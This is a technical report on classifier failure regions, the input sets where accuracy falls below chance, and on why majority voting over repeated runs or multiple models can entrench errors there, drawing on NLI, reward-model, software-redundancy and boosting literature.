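# Input regions where a classifier does worse than chance: finding them and spending human labels on them

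## What a failure region is and how it is described

A failure region is a describable set of inputs on which a classifier is right less often than random guessing would be. A classifier can have one and still score well on average, because a few hundred inputs with poor results barely lower an average that includes thousands with good results. Taking the most common answer from several runs or several classifiers, which is meant to improve accuracy, tends to make the wrong answer more likely inside a failure region. Finding these regions requires people to supply correct answers, which takes time and money.

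In this report, a classifier is anything that takes an input and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as a spam filter or a language model that judges which of two replies is better. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Both depend on the input distribution, which is how often each kind of input turns up, so a spam filter's accuracy can differ between an office's mail and a hospital's. The chance level is the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random, which is one half with two possible answers and 1/k with k.

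### Mass, local error and boundary

A voter is anything whose answer counts in a vote: a repeated sample from one model, a different model, a program version or a person. The local error rate is the probability that a randomly drawn voter is wrong on a given input. If a language model is given the same contract a hundred times and misreads it thirty times, the local error rate on that contract is about 30%. A region's error rate is the average of the local error rates inside it, and its mass is the share of all inputs that fall in it.

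The term "failure region" comes from software testing. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) recounts that testers noticed long ago that the inputs on which a program fails tend to cluster. The survey describes a faulty program by its failure rate, the proportion of all possible inputs that cause a failure, and its failure pattern, the shape and location of those inputs. Mass is similar to the failure rate, but it weights each input by how often it occurs. Unlike a conventional program, a classifier need not fail on every input in a failure region. Its error rate there can be 80%, or 55%.

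A useful boundary for a failure region has to pick out new members without knowing their correct labels. This rules out the set of all the classifier's mistakes, on which any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy, because identifying that set requires the right answers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) has much the same requirement, that a group be coherent, meaning that it matches a concept a domain expert would recognise. Its example is a set of models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The models had come to rely on chest drains, which doctors typically insert as treatment, so they often erred on patients without chest drains, a description a physician can act on.

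Some descriptions of a failure region include the correct label. "Collapsed lungs without chest drains" is a good diagnosis of the model's problem, but a hospital cannot use it to pick out doubtful X-rays because it doesn't yet know whether the lung has collapsed. It can use "X-rays without chest drains", though the error rate in this wider group is lower if the model classifies healthy patients well. This difference matters in several of the published cases below.

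### The running example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases with two possible answers each, a classifier has an error rate of 80% in one region of 500 cases and 5% on the other 9,500. The region produces 0.80 × 500 = 400 errors and the rest produce 0.05 × 9,500 = 475, so the overall error rate is 875 / 10,000 = 8.75%. The region contains 5% of the cases (its mass) and 46% of the errors.

The average error rate of 8.75% does not show that there is a failure region, since a classifier with that error rate on every kind of input would have the same average and no failure region. The average only limits how large a region can be. If more than half the answers in a region are wrong, its mass must be below 0.0875 / 0.5, or 17.5%, because otherwise it would contain more errors than the classifier makes in total.

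The region's 80% error rate could arise in more than one way. Each of the 500 cases might have a local error rate of 80%, or voters might always be wrong on 400 of them and always right on the other 100. A single pass gives about 400 errors either way, but voting affects the two arrangements differently. The running example assumes the first, simpler arrangement, in which every case has a local error rate of 80% inside the region and 5% outside it.

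### Random error and systematic error

Random error varies when someone repeats a question, while systematic error stays the same. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same judge can give different verdicts on an identical pair of replies. How often this happens varies a great deal by question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists the flip rate, a measure of how often the verdict changed on repetition, for ten questions put to GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 46% on one coding question, close to a coin toss, and 0% on one reasoning question and one knowledge question.

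A flip rate of zero is evidence only that the judge is consistent. If its fixed verdict is wrong, its local error rate is 100%, and repeating the judgment will never reveal the error. Many errors are partly systematic and partly random. For example, a judge with a local error rate of 80% strongly favours the wrong answer but varies enough to give the right one a fifth of the time.

Whether an error counts as systematic also depends on what varies between queries. An error that recurs in a hundred repetitions of one prompt may disappear when someone rewords the prompt or uses a different model.

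Systematic errors often come from a rule that worked on the training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, imagine a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may use colour alone, and it will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Their search method assumes that such errors cluster in particular parts of the input space, as the white dogs do here.

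Misleading features probably explain most below-chance accuracy. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common reasons a classifier does poorly on a group of inputs: the group is rare in the training data, a feature that usually accompanies the answer is misleading there, or the group's labels are unusually noisy. Rarity alone should leave the classifier guessing, with accuracy near chance. For it to do reliably worse than chance, it must have learned a rule that favors wrong answers in that group, or the labels used to score it must be wrong.

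### Below average, below chance and outvoted

Three conditions are easy to confuse. A classifier can do worse on a group than it does on average, or it can do worse on that group than chance. The third condition concerns a single input, where the right answer is outvoted if the classifier is more likely to give one particular wrong answer.

Classifiers commonly score below their average on some groups of examples, and this often does no harm to a vote. Eyuboglu and colleagues define a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. They count a model as degraded on a slice when it scores worse there than on the rest of the data by more than a chosen margin, which was ten points of accuracy in their experiments. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on a slice and 95% elsewhere is degraded on that slice. If there are only two possible answers and the errors are mostly random, voting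 still helps on such a slice.

With two possible answers, the right answer is below chance on an input exactly when it is outvoted. If its probability p is less than one half, the wrong answer has probability 1 − p, which is more than one half.

With k possible answers, if the probability p of the right answer is below 1/k, the k − 1 wrong answers share more than (k − 1)/k between them. That averages more than 1/k each, so at least one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. But a wrong answer can also be the most likely when p is above 1/k. For example, with four answers, where chance is 25%, the right answer might have probability 30%, one wrong answer 40%, and the other two 15% each. Accuracy is above chance, but a plurality vote, which takes the answer given most often, will settle on the wrong answer as independent voters are added. If the three wrong answers instead have probabilities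 of 24%, 23% and 23%, accuracy is still 30% but the vote will settle on the right answer.

If a classifier chooses among k answers and its accuracy in a region is above one half, no wrong answer can be more common there than the right one. If its accuracy is below 1/k, at least one wrong answer must be more common. Between those values, accuracy alone is not enough to tell, because the result depends on how the errors are spread over the wrong answers. Anyone checking a classifier with more than two answers should therefore record which wrong answer it gave.

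Voting works input by input, while accuracy figures describe groups, so a region below chance may contain inputs on which the right answer leads. How many it can contain depends on the region's average error. With two answers and an average error of 80%, the error rate on individual inputs must exceed 50% for at least 60% of them, because even 100% error on 60% of the inputs and 50% error on the rest only just averages 80%. When the average error is barely over 50%, the same reasoning guarantees an error rate above 50% for only a very small share of the inputs.

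### Documented cases

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs fit this shortcut and 261 contradict it, which encourages models to learn it. McCoy et al. built a test called HANS from templates, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest.

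BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On the three groups of HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, against a chance level of 50%. Expert annotators agreed with 97% of the labels they checked, so bad labels do not explain the low scores. BERT's accuracy also varied by sentence type. It was right about half the time on one type of conditional sentence and never right on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

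The right answer for every pair in those three groups is "non-entailment", so the groups are partly defined by the label. Across all pairs with simple word overlap, whatever their answer, BERT's accuracy is about 56% (the mean of 95% and 16%), a little above chance, so "all the words overlap" is not a failure region in the mix that HANS uses. "Subject and object have traded places" does describe a failure region, and a reader can recognise it from the two sentences alone.

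McCoy and colleagues largely removed the problem for BERT by adding 30,000 pairs of the same types to its training data, after which it scored 100% on all three groups. Without such examples, the problem persists. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT gets 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut misleads. A debiasing method raises accuracy on those pairs to 54.3% on average over three training runs, with a spread of almost 19 points. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Their accuracy on HANS was poor when the prompt contained no worked examples, and far better with even one. These scores cover HANS as a whole, and a model that always answered "entailment" would get half of it right.

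Reward models, which score a language model's replies, are another case. Developers use the scores in training, so a reward model's errors pass into the model it helps to train. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of replies, one correct and one incorrect, written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48, while a longer account with a factual error scored 4.66.

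The best model overall averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% when the correct reply had the richer style and 46.6% when the incorrect reply did. The second case is the benchmark's Hard condition, where the model scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. Chance is 50%, and thirteen of the twenty highest-ranked models scored below it on Hard.

A later reward model had the same weakness. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a common preference dataset and measured 42.4% accuracy on Hard. Reweighting the training pairs raised this to 56.6% but lowered accuracy on the easy pairs from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 66.9% to 66.4%, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

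A group that can be identified only by knowing which reply is correct is also a hard case. If the richer reply were right half the time, the leading model of 2024 would get about 68% of the unequal pairs right. A bias towards one answer can produce such figures on any task. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 26.6% of yes/no forecasting questions whose answer was yes and on 70.0% of the negated versions, whose answer was no. The average is 48.3%, close to guessing, so it would be a stretch to call the yes questions a region.

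*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, November 2025) gives a cleaner example. It reports how 24 language models answered 13,000 questions. Some questions asked the model to confirm that a user who writes "I believe that..." holds the belief. The right answer is yes whether or not the belief is true. An earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), lists the options as yes, no and undeterminable, so chance is one third. When the belief was false, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%, well below chance. GPT-4o's fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, which is still above chance, so for GPT-4o these questions are a bad slice but not a failure region.

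The boundary here depends on whose belief the question is about, not on the answer, and it is surprisingly sharp. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the same title (2025), the newer models in the study were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user spoke in the first person. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was 1.6%. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of answering the question.

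A failure region can also lie at the edge of a model's training data. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, tested on 389 molecules structurally remote from those it was trained on. The probability that it ranked a random molecule that crosses above a random one that does not was 0.409, where chance is 0.5. More remote molecules were less likely to cross, but the model scored them as more likely to. Among molecules of similar remoteness, its ranking was still better than chance, so the reversal appears only in comparisons between nearer and more remote molecules.

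## Deciding whether a majority vote will help

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to an odd number of voters choosing between two answers. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out that, under these assumptions, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

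The theorem follows from what happens when two voters join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if it was decided by a single vote, in which case two wrong votes overturn a right majority and two right votes correct a wrong one. A correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a reversal of a right majority. That ratio is 19 to 1 when voters are right 95% of the time, but 1 to 4 when they are right 20% of the time, so at 20% each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right.

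By the same theorem, a majority vote among voters who are usually wrong therefore becomes more reliably wrong as voters are added. *Odds Law* (2026) bounds how quickly this happens. If p is below one half, a majority of n voters is right with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²). At a local error rate of 80%, this guarantees that a majority of 17 voters has less than a 5% chance of being right. At a local error rate of 60%, the same guarantee takes 150 voters. The numbers actually needed are smaller, but they also grow as the local error rate approaches 50%.

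### Average accuracy is not enough

The theorem applies to a single question, so applying it to a classifier's average accuracy assumes that every input is equally hard. In the running example, the average accuracy is 91.25%, but no individual case has that accuracy. The theorem's condition holds for the 9,500 cases outside the failure region and fails for the 500 inside it.

Voters' errors can also be correlated in a way that the average error rate doesn't show. If one voter is wrong on a randomly chosen case, the probability that a second voter is wrong on it too rises from 8.75% to 39%, because 46% of the errors lie in the failure region. This happens when the same cases are hard for both voters, even if they haven't copied each other or shared any information.

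*More, better or different?* (2024) remarks that the basic theorem rests on stronger assumptions than any real situation is likely to satisfy. Some can be relaxed, including the requirement that all voters be equally good. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a group in which most voters are guessing and a minority know the answer. The guesses tend to cancel out, so the minority decides the result. However, someone in the group still has to be better than chance on the question at hand.

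### Eckhardt and Lee's model

The standard treatment of inputs that differ in difficulty comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied having several teams each write a program to the same specification and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers had long used redundant hardware in a similar way, assuming that components wear out independently. But programs fail because of design faults, and separate teams may well make mistakes on the same inputs.

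Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, their intensity function θ(x) is the proportion of that population whose programs fail on x. This is the local error rate under another name, with programs as the voters. They then draw N programs at random, with N odd. On a fixed input each program fails with probability θ(x), independently of the rest, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The majority is wrong with probability

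h(θ, N) = Σ C(N, j) θ^j (1 − θ)^(N − j), with j running from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j programs out of N. The expected failure rate of the vote is the average of h(θ(x), N) over the input distribution. For three voters, h simplifies to 3θ² − 2θ³.

The model assumes that voters are independent on each input, which is much weaker than assuming that their failures are independent overall. The probability that two voters are both wrong is the average of θ², whereas if failures were independent overall, it would be the square of the average of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if θ is the same on practically every input. In the running example, two voters are both wrong on about 344 of the 10,000 cases, while overall independence would give 77.

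This problem persists even when the error rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that all succeed on about 99% of inputs. On each remaining input, at most 10% of the programs fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen. They had no measurements of θ for real software and chose these figures for illustration. However, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, cite experiments in which separately written programs gave identical wrong answers surprisingly often.

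The formula gives the average over all the panels one might draw. A particular panel can do better or worse than that. For example, it can do better if its members happen to fail on different inputs.

### When more voters help, and where the error ends up

Eckhardt and Lee give a sufficient condition for a vote to be at least as good as one voter on average. For every band of local error rates above 50%, such as 70% to 80%, the mirror-image band, 20% to 30%, must contain at least as large a share of the inputs. This is sufficient because of a symmetry in h: a vote adds as much to the error on an input at 80% as it subtracts from the error on an input at 20%. The condition holds automatically if no input has a local error rate above 50%.

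Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows that the same condition guarantees something stronger. Accuracy then never falls as voters join in pairs, and no pair adds more than the one before it. (Adding a single voter to an odd group changes nothing on average, provided a fair coin breaks ties.)

The condition is sufficient, but it isn't necessary. The running example violates it, because 5% of the cases have a local error rate of 80% and none have 20%. A vote still helps there:

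| Voters | Error inside the region | Error outside it | Wrong answers in 10,000 | Overall error | Overall error if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 5.00% | 875 | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.73% | 517 | 5.17% | 2.16% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 482 | 4.82% | 0.59% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 0.02% | 485 | 4.85% | 0.17% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 500 | 5.00% | 0% |

Three voters remove about 40% of the errors, almost entirely by correcting random mistakes outside the region. After five voters, few of those mistakes remain, and the growing error inside the region outweighs any further gains. As voters are added, the majority gets wrong more and more of the roughly 100 cases in the region that a single voter gets right. But the overall error changes so little after five voters that someone watching it would probably conclude that voting had merely stopped helping.

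As the last row illustrates, when N grows, h tends to 0 on inputs where θ is below one half and to 1 where it is above, and stays at one half where θ is exactly one half. The error of the vote therefore tends to the mass of the inputs with local error above one half, plus half the mass of the inputs at exactly one half. This limit doesn't depend on how far above one half the local error is. The vote would eventually make as many errors on 500 cases that each have 51% local error as on 500 cases at 80%, though it would need far more voters to get there.

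A simple way to decide whether to use a very large vote is to compare the current error rate with the share of inputs on which the classifier is usually wrong. In the running example these are 8.75% and 5%, so a large vote is worth using. Adding more of these voters will not correct the 500 errors that remain, which require human labels.

### A vote that ends worse than one voter

A majority vote can also do worse than a single voter. Suppose 60% of inputs have a local error rate of 5% and the other 40% have a local error rate of 60%. One voter is wrong on 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27% of inputs. Three voters are wrong on 26.4%, a small improvement, but five are wrong on 27.4%. With 31 voters the error is about 35%, and it approaches 40% as more voters are added.

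Ordering thirty voters because three gave a gain would be a serious mistake. Average accuracy does not reveal the problem, since at 73% it is well above one half.

Liu's analysis explains why the early trend is a poor guide. When a group grows from 2n + 1 voters to 2n + 3, its accuracy on an input with error rate θ changes by an amount proportional to (θ(1 − θ))^(n+1) × (1 − 2θ). Accuracy therefore rises if θ is below one half and falls if it is above. Because θ(1 − θ) is largest at one half and shrinks towards 0 and 1, the changes die out fastest on inputs with extreme error rates and continue longest on those near an even split. In both examples the bad inputs are closer to one half than the good ones, so accuracy keeps falling on the bad inputs after it has mostly stopped rising on the good ones. Liu also constructs a population of inputs for which accuracy changes direction infinitely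 often.

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the same high-school physics questions repeatedly and took the most common answer to each. Accuracy rose with the first few calls and then fell. As calls were added, accuracy rose steadily on the questions that a very large vote would get right and fell steadily on those it would get wrong.

For two answers and two kinds of input they also derive the best number of voters. If a share α of inputs has accuracy p₁ above one half, and the rest have accuracy p₂ below it, and accuracy rises before it falls, the best number is the odd number nearest to

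2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

This comes to 5.5 in the running example, which gives five voters, and 2.4 in the example above, which gives three. The formula is of limited use, since someone who knew all three quantities would already know which inputs to exclude from the vote.

Voting has limits with more recent models too. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer International Mathematical Olympiad problems many times in parallel, took the most common answer, and then picked the best solution that reached it. More samples improved accuracy only up to a point. The evidence is thin, with three problems and five trials of each, but the theory predicts a plateau when a model is usually wrong on some problems.

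### Repeating a deterministic classifier

If the voters are repeated runs of a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to a given input, every local error rate is either 0% or 100%. Since h(0, N) = 0 and h(1, N) = 1 for every N, the vote has exactly the same error rate as a single run but costs more.

Most language models are somewhere between this and the running example. Liu (2026) proves in a second paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, that moving from one call to three can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree about an input. At a low temperature (the parameter that controls how random a model's output is), two calls to Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on about 0.6% of examples in a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Three votes could therefore change its accuracy by at most about 0.3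 percentage points, or just under half a point after allowing for sampling error.

Raising the temperature makes voting more useful. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on a test of duplicate questions, the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points, but single-call accuracy fell. Some of that gain only makes up for the randomness the higher temperature introduced. The gain can still change which model is best. On another test, Phi-4-mini at a high temperature trailed Llama at a low one by 0.86 points with one call but led by 1.04 points with five votes.

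Varying the prompt is another way to get different answers. It changes the population of voters and so can change the local error rate. If one wording gives 80% error on an input and another gives 10%, an even mixture gives 45% and majority voting helps again. If the second wording gives 40%, the mixture gives 60% and the vote still fails. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of varied prompts on programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82% to 90%, but there was no such benefit under majority voting. This makes sense, because a program that tests every attempt can find a right answer that turns up only twice in a hundred, while two votes in a hundred are too few to win a majority.

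### A test with two labelled calls

Whether a majority vote will help depends on local error rates, which nobody can observe directly. Liu's second paper gives a partial check for questions with two answers. It requires running the classifier only twice on each input in a random sample with known correct answers, then counting the inputs on which exactly one run is right and those on which both are wrong. If the classifier is right more than half the time overall and the first count is more than twice the second, a majority vote of three runs will be more accurate than a single run, whatever the local error rates are.

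In the running example, two runs would split on about 1,063 of the 10,000 cases and both be wrong on 344. The check passes because 1,063 is more than twice 344. In the 60/40 example, the runs split on 24.9% of inputs and are both wrong on 14.6%, so the check fails. Three votes still help very slightly in this case, so failing the check does not prove that they will hurt.

These proportions describe the whole population of inputs, so estimates from a small sample need a margin for error. Liu includes this margin when applying the method to Llama on duplicate questions, and concludes from two calls per example that three votes would gain at least 0.70 points. A third call on a subset of the examples gave an observed gain of 3.22 points. The 0.70-point bound is conservative because it covers the worst set of local error rates that fits the data.

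Passing the check is not reliable evidence that a large vote will help. In the running example, Liu's bounds with two calls per case put the three-vote error between 4.1% and 7.6%, but the error as the number of voters grows could approach anything from 0% to 13.6%, and the upper end is well above the single-voter error of 8.75%. Making J calls on each labelled input is enough to estimate the accuracy of any vote of up to J voters. For larger votes, Liu proves that two populations can look identical in the data and still differ in accuracy. The safest policy is to test the number of votes one intends to use.

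All of this assumes that the calls are independent once the input is fixed. Fresh samples from a model usually are, but calls may not be if they have earlier answers in their context or reuse a stored response.

### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can give a different result from an absolute-majority vote, which needs more than half the votes. McAllister and colleagues give the example of eleven programs and three possible outputs. If the right output gets five votes and the others get three each, an absolute-majority vote produces no winner, but a plurality vote returns the right output. In one of their simulations, five programs with accuracies from 36% to 82% chose among four outputs. The vote was right 73.5% of the time under the absolute-majority rule and 85.1% under plurality. The best single program, at 82%, did better than the absolute-majority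 vote and slightly worse than the plurality vote.

*New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu, 2023) proves that, as the number of independent voters grows, the error of a plurality vote falls towards 0 if the right answer is more probable than each wrong answer, and rises towards 1 if any wrong answer is more probable than the right one. The limit from Eckhardt and Lee's model therefore carries over to plurality votes, whose error tends to the mass of the inputs on which some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, plus part of the mass of any inputs on which the right answer ties for most probable.

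*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats each wrong answer as taking a fixed share of the errors and derives a critical success rate, the probability above which the right answer wins a large vote. If the most common wrong answer takes a share c of the errors, this threshold is c/(1 + c). When all errors go to one wrong answer, c is 1 and the threshold is one half, as with two answers. When errors are spread evenly over k − 1 wrong answers, the threshold is 1/k, the chance level. With four answers, if the most common wrong answer takes 60% of the errors, the threshold is 37.5%.

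McAllister and colleagues derive the 1/k threshold for errors that are spread evenly, and warn that this is the best case. A conspicuous fault can make most failing programs give the same output, so that voting on a question with many possible answers becomes almost like voting on one with two. This probably happens quite often in failure regions, since a misleading feature usually leads to one wrong answer.

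A narrow lead also takes many votes to show reliably. In the earlier example, with the right answer at 30% and wrong answers at 24%, 23% and 23%, a bound from Aeeneh and colleagues guarantees the right answer a 95% chance of winning only after about 1,200 votes. The number actually needed is lower but still in the hundreds, so in a panel of five or seven the right answer will often lose even though it is the most likely choice for each voter.

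The theorems give each class a single set of probabilities, as though every input with the same correct answer were equally hard. A classifier can therefore meet the condition for a class on average but fail it on a subset of that class, just as good average accuracy can hide a region where the classifier does worse than chance.

### Why boosting needs more than average accuracy

In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that weak learners, meaning methods that produce classifiers only slightly better than guessing, can be turned into a classifier of arbitrarily high accuracy. His method, boosting, trains its classifiers one after another. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (Zhu, 2018) calls it a common misconception that a majority vote over many mediocre classifiers will achieve the same result.

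Zhu shows how a simple vote can fail when classifiers are better than chance on average. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, and the average classifier labels 95% of positives and 84% of negatives as positive, as BERT does on the word-overlap pairs described earlier when "entailment" is the positive class. Its accuracy is about 56%, but a majority vote among many such classifiers will label everything positive and be right half the time. To avoid this, the classifiers must on average be right at least half the time on each class. Zhu's argument also requires the total correlation between classifiers to stay limited, a condition that fails if every pair is equally correlated.

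Boosting avoids this problem by increasing the weight, after each round, of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. The next classifier must then beat chance on the reweighted examples. Schapire's guarantee requires the learner to do this for every possible weighting, which is much harder than doing well on average because some weightings put nearly all the weight on the hardest examples.

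In the running example, the failure region starts with 5% of the weight. In AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, the examples that a classifier got wrong carry half the total weight in the next round, which raises the region's share to about 23%. The original classifier is right 20% of the time inside the region and 95% of the time outside it, so it falls below chance once the region has more than 60% of the weight (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 95% = 50%). For boosting to continue past that point, the learner has to find a different rule that works inside the region. If it can't, the weak-learning condition is false and the guarantee does not apply.

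Boosting can look for such a rule because it uses the correct answers in its training examples to set the weights. A vote over repeated runs has no correct answers to use, so it treats an input on which all seven voters are wrong the same as one on which all seven are right.

### Reliability amplification

The same issue arose in a proposal for making AI agents safer. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano was considering how to build a capable agent by combining many decisions of a weaker one. If each decision has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad decision spoils the result, a combination of ten fails almost 10% of the time. Christiano therefore also suggested reliability amplification, a step that would combine copies of an agent into one that fails less often than any single copy.

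In the simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among the most approved. If each copy independently goes wrong with a small probability ε, two or more go wrong with probability about 3ε², which is 0.03% when ε is 1%. The remaining danger is a single bad copy. Christiano hoped the two good copies could recognise each other's proposals as good at least somewhat better than chance. This is harder than ordinary voting because there may be many acceptable actions, and the good copies have to agree on one.

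A reader objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If the agent is very likely to fail on some questions, combining copies makes failure on them even more likely, just as three voters in the failure region turn an 80% error rate into 89.6%.

The reader also gave the answer, which agrees with Christiano's definitions. Reliability amplification is only for agents that usually behave well on every input. Reducing the number of inputs on which an agent usually fails is a separate problem, which Christiano called security amplification. He proposed measuring it by how hard such inputs are to find. The suggested method was to break an input into small pieces so that no copy of the agent saw the whole trigger for the failure. Christiano later added that this would not work on its own.

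Separating the problems answers the objection logically, but the hard part still requires a method that does not yet exist. Christiano also thought security amplification was probably possible only for systems that rarely fail on random inputs. The classifier in the running example would not qualify, because one in twenty ordinary cases lies in its failure region.

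## Measuring how far voters share their errors

A majority vote among many voters gives the wrong answer on inputs where most voters are wrong, so anyone considering using one needs to know how common those inputs are. Measuring this requires a sample of inputs with known correct answers and many votes on each.

### Estimating local error from repeated votes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the classifier will face, and have people label them with the correct answers.
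2. Collect the same number of independent votes on every input in the sample.
3. Divide the wrong votes on each input by the total. This estimates the input's local error rate.
4. Count the inputs whose estimate is above one half. Their share of the sample estimates the mass that a very large vote would get wrong.

With more than two possible answers, step 4 counts the inputs on which some wrong answer gets more votes than the right one.

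Suppose someone does this in the running example with 400 labelled cases and 25 votes on each. About 20 of the cases will come from the failure region and average 20 wrong votes, while the other 380 will average just over one. The two groups barely overlap, so the bad cases are easy to count. If 20 cases turn out bad, a 95% confidence interval for the region's mass runs from about 3% to 8%. Extra votes will not narrow it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 400 labels.

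The estimate is less accurate when each input has few votes. With an odd number of votes, an input counts as bad exactly when a majority vote of that size gets it wrong, so the procedure measures the error of a small vote instead of the large one of interest. In the earlier example, where 40% of inputs have a local error rate of 60%, five votes per input would give an estimated bad share of about 27%. Getting within one percentage point of the true 40% takes about 90 votes per input.

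The blur can also make good inputs look bad. An input with a local error rate of 40% has a 32% chance of getting at least three wrong votes out of five, and a 15% chance of getting at least 13 out of 25. In the running example, three votes per case would mark about 517 of the 10,000 cases as bad, close to the true 500, but would include 69 ordinary cases and miss 52 cases in the region. To save votes, one can start with perhaps 25 per input and collect more only where the count is close.

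Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 350 answers from each of 15 models on each question. Their questions ask for rough numerical estimates, so they measured how far each answer was from the truth. They split the variance of this error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part that changes from one answer to the next, and corrected the shared part for sampling noise. For the median model, the shared part was 91% of the total, and averaging more answers from the same model cannot reduce that part.

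### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

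Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more fail on a given input, by subtracting from 1 the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails. Under independence, this would happen on about 126 inputs in a million, but they observed 1,255. The difference is 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

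Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle at each point is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values.

The experiment showed that the programs' errors were not independent on this problem, but it did not find a failure region. No input made more than eight programs fail, so a vote of all 27 would never have failed. A vote of three reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% for one program to 0.004%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

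Knight and Leveson report those averages in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, their response to Algirdas Avizienis, an advocate of voting among separately written programs, and three of his former students. These critics argued that the students who wrote the experiment's programs had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests per program were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own study of six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

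Knight and Leveson replied that a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, that different faults can make this happen, and that the critics had not reported whether it did. They also cited a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, that tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Judging by the evidence they quote, Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument.

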